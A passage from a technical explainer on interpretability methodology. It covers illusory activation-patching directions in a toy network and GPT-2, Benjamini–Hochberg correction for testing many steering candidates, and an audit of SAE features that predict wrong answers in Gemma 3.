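(4/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) = (2, 2, 0)

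The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention works perfectly, although the network never uses this direction. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second converts it into an effect on the output, so copying either unit alone would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search, which learns directions from labelled examples, to look for the direction that encodes which of the two names came first. They searched inside the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found to play little part in the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the average preference is gone.

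| What they replaced | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(In the MLP, the "unread part" is the part that the layer's output matrix ignores. In the residual stream, it is the part ignored by the three attention heads that do most of the work of copying the name.)

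The MLP direction had a substantial effect, but most of it disappeared without the unread part, and replacing the whole MLP activation didn't reduce the preference at all. The residual stream direction passed both checks. The illusion can easily arise in the MLP because it has 3,072 hidden values and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions don't affect the output. The researchers found a working direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

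They recommend searching in the residual stream, where SAEs and MFAs for steering are usually applied. All the information about a token that later layers receive from earlier ones passes through it, and in GPT-2 they found no direction at that depth that goes unread by every later component. SAE features and MFA loadings are also less likely to exploit unread directions than the masks and learned subspaces in the RAVEL experiments, because their training doesn't reward an effect on the output.

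Ordinary steering can still activate an inactive pathway, and more easily than copying can. Adding (0, 2, 0) to the toy network's activation changes the output from 1 to 5 without needing the first unit, though no real input would produce the resulting activation.

Whether this matters depends on whether the claim is that the direction controls the behaviour or that it explains how the model produces it. Makelov and colleagues make the same distinction for fact editing, where an edit is allowed to change how the model works, but its success in one place doesn't show that the model stored the fact there. Three checks help to separate a working control from an explanation: the candidate's value should differ between texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, removing the candidate should have some effect, and the steered activation should not be far outside the normal range. The MFA's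 density p(x) could help to measure the last of these.

### Correcting for the number of tests

If we test enough candidates, some useless ones will pass by chance. Suppose a useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing the final test and a good one has a 90% chance. Without a screen, the 10,000 candidates in the earlier example would produce 450 true successes and 475 false ones. With the screen, they would produce 360 true successes and about 48 false ones. Screening therefore makes a pass more trustworthy and reduces the work. This holds only if the useless candidates that pass the screen are no more likely than other useless candidates to pass the final test, so the final test needs fresh prompts.

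To calculate a p-value for a candidate, we can compare its score with the scores of random vectors:

p = (1 + number of random vectors that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random vectors)

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then keeps the expected share of false successes below a chosen level q. We sort the p-values of all m tested candidates from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

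p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

That candidate and all those before it pass. Suppose five candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.3, and q is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. With no correction, four would have passed. With the Bonferroni correction, which requires every p-value to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, only one would have passed.

The number of random vectors determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.005 with 199 vectors. If we test 1,350 candidates, the threshold kq/m reaches 0.005 only at k = 135, so either at least 135 candidates pass or none do. With 999 random vectors, this minimum falls to 27. All the SAE features can use one set of random vectors if the features share a scale of strengths, but testing 999 vectors in full would take almost as much generation as testing the candidates.

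When the screen and the test use the same prompts and responses, m should be the number of candidates before screening, because any of them could have passed the screen by luck. Here m would be 10,000 instead of 1,350.

### Features that predict wrong answers

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used many of these controls in their audit, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They looked for SAE features that predict when a model will get a multiple-choice question wrong, then tested whether changing those features changes the answer. They used the 1- and 4-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 3 with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, and divided eight sets of questions into separate parts for finding features, validating them and testing interventions.

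| Stage | Features left |
|---|---|
| Some evidence of predicting errors | 81,304 |
| Low risk of artefacts, and consistent evidence from at least two datasets | 2,205 |
| Highest-ranked | 300 |
| Decoder vector favours or opposes the right answer's letter | 55 |

(The researchers counted a feature separately for each model, layer and SAE.)

The second stage removed most of the features on the list. A feature can predict errors because it responds to the format, for example if it is active when the right answer is labelled A and the model tends to get those questions wrong. The researchers therefore presented each question with different templates and answer orders, and measured how strongly each feature depended on the right answer's letter, the template, the order, and the topic or length of the text. They removed every feature that ranked in the top fifth for any of these.

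They then changed each of the 55 features on the test prompts where it was most active, using up to ten prompts per setting. They set the feature to zero, set it to its average, or increased it by one, two or four standard deviations. For controls, they used randomly chosen features that were also active on the test prompts.

When the researchers intervened on the question or the answer options, the selected features changed the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one by an average of 0.187 logits, compared with 0.146 for the random features. The selected features corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random ones. Both differences were larger than chance would explain, but they were small. Of 41,280 interventions, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 turned a right answer into a wrong one.

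The controls changed the conclusion in two places. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features moved the gap by 0.154 logits, less than the 0.237 logits for random features. After adjusting for the size of each intervention, the advantage of the selected features remained clear only for the answer options. A stronger setting didn't reliably help either, since the effect grew steadily with strength for only 52% of feature-prompt combinations.

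Removing format artefacts seems to have been worthwhile, although it didn't produce features that repair errors. For comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for finding features linked to hallucinations, and 95.5% of the features it used failed their artefact check in every setting. These features moved the gap between answers by 1.76 logits, over ten times as much as the selected features, but did not correct detectably more answers. They were also active on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected features. A pre-screen based only on the size of logit changes would have ranked the HalluSAE features first.
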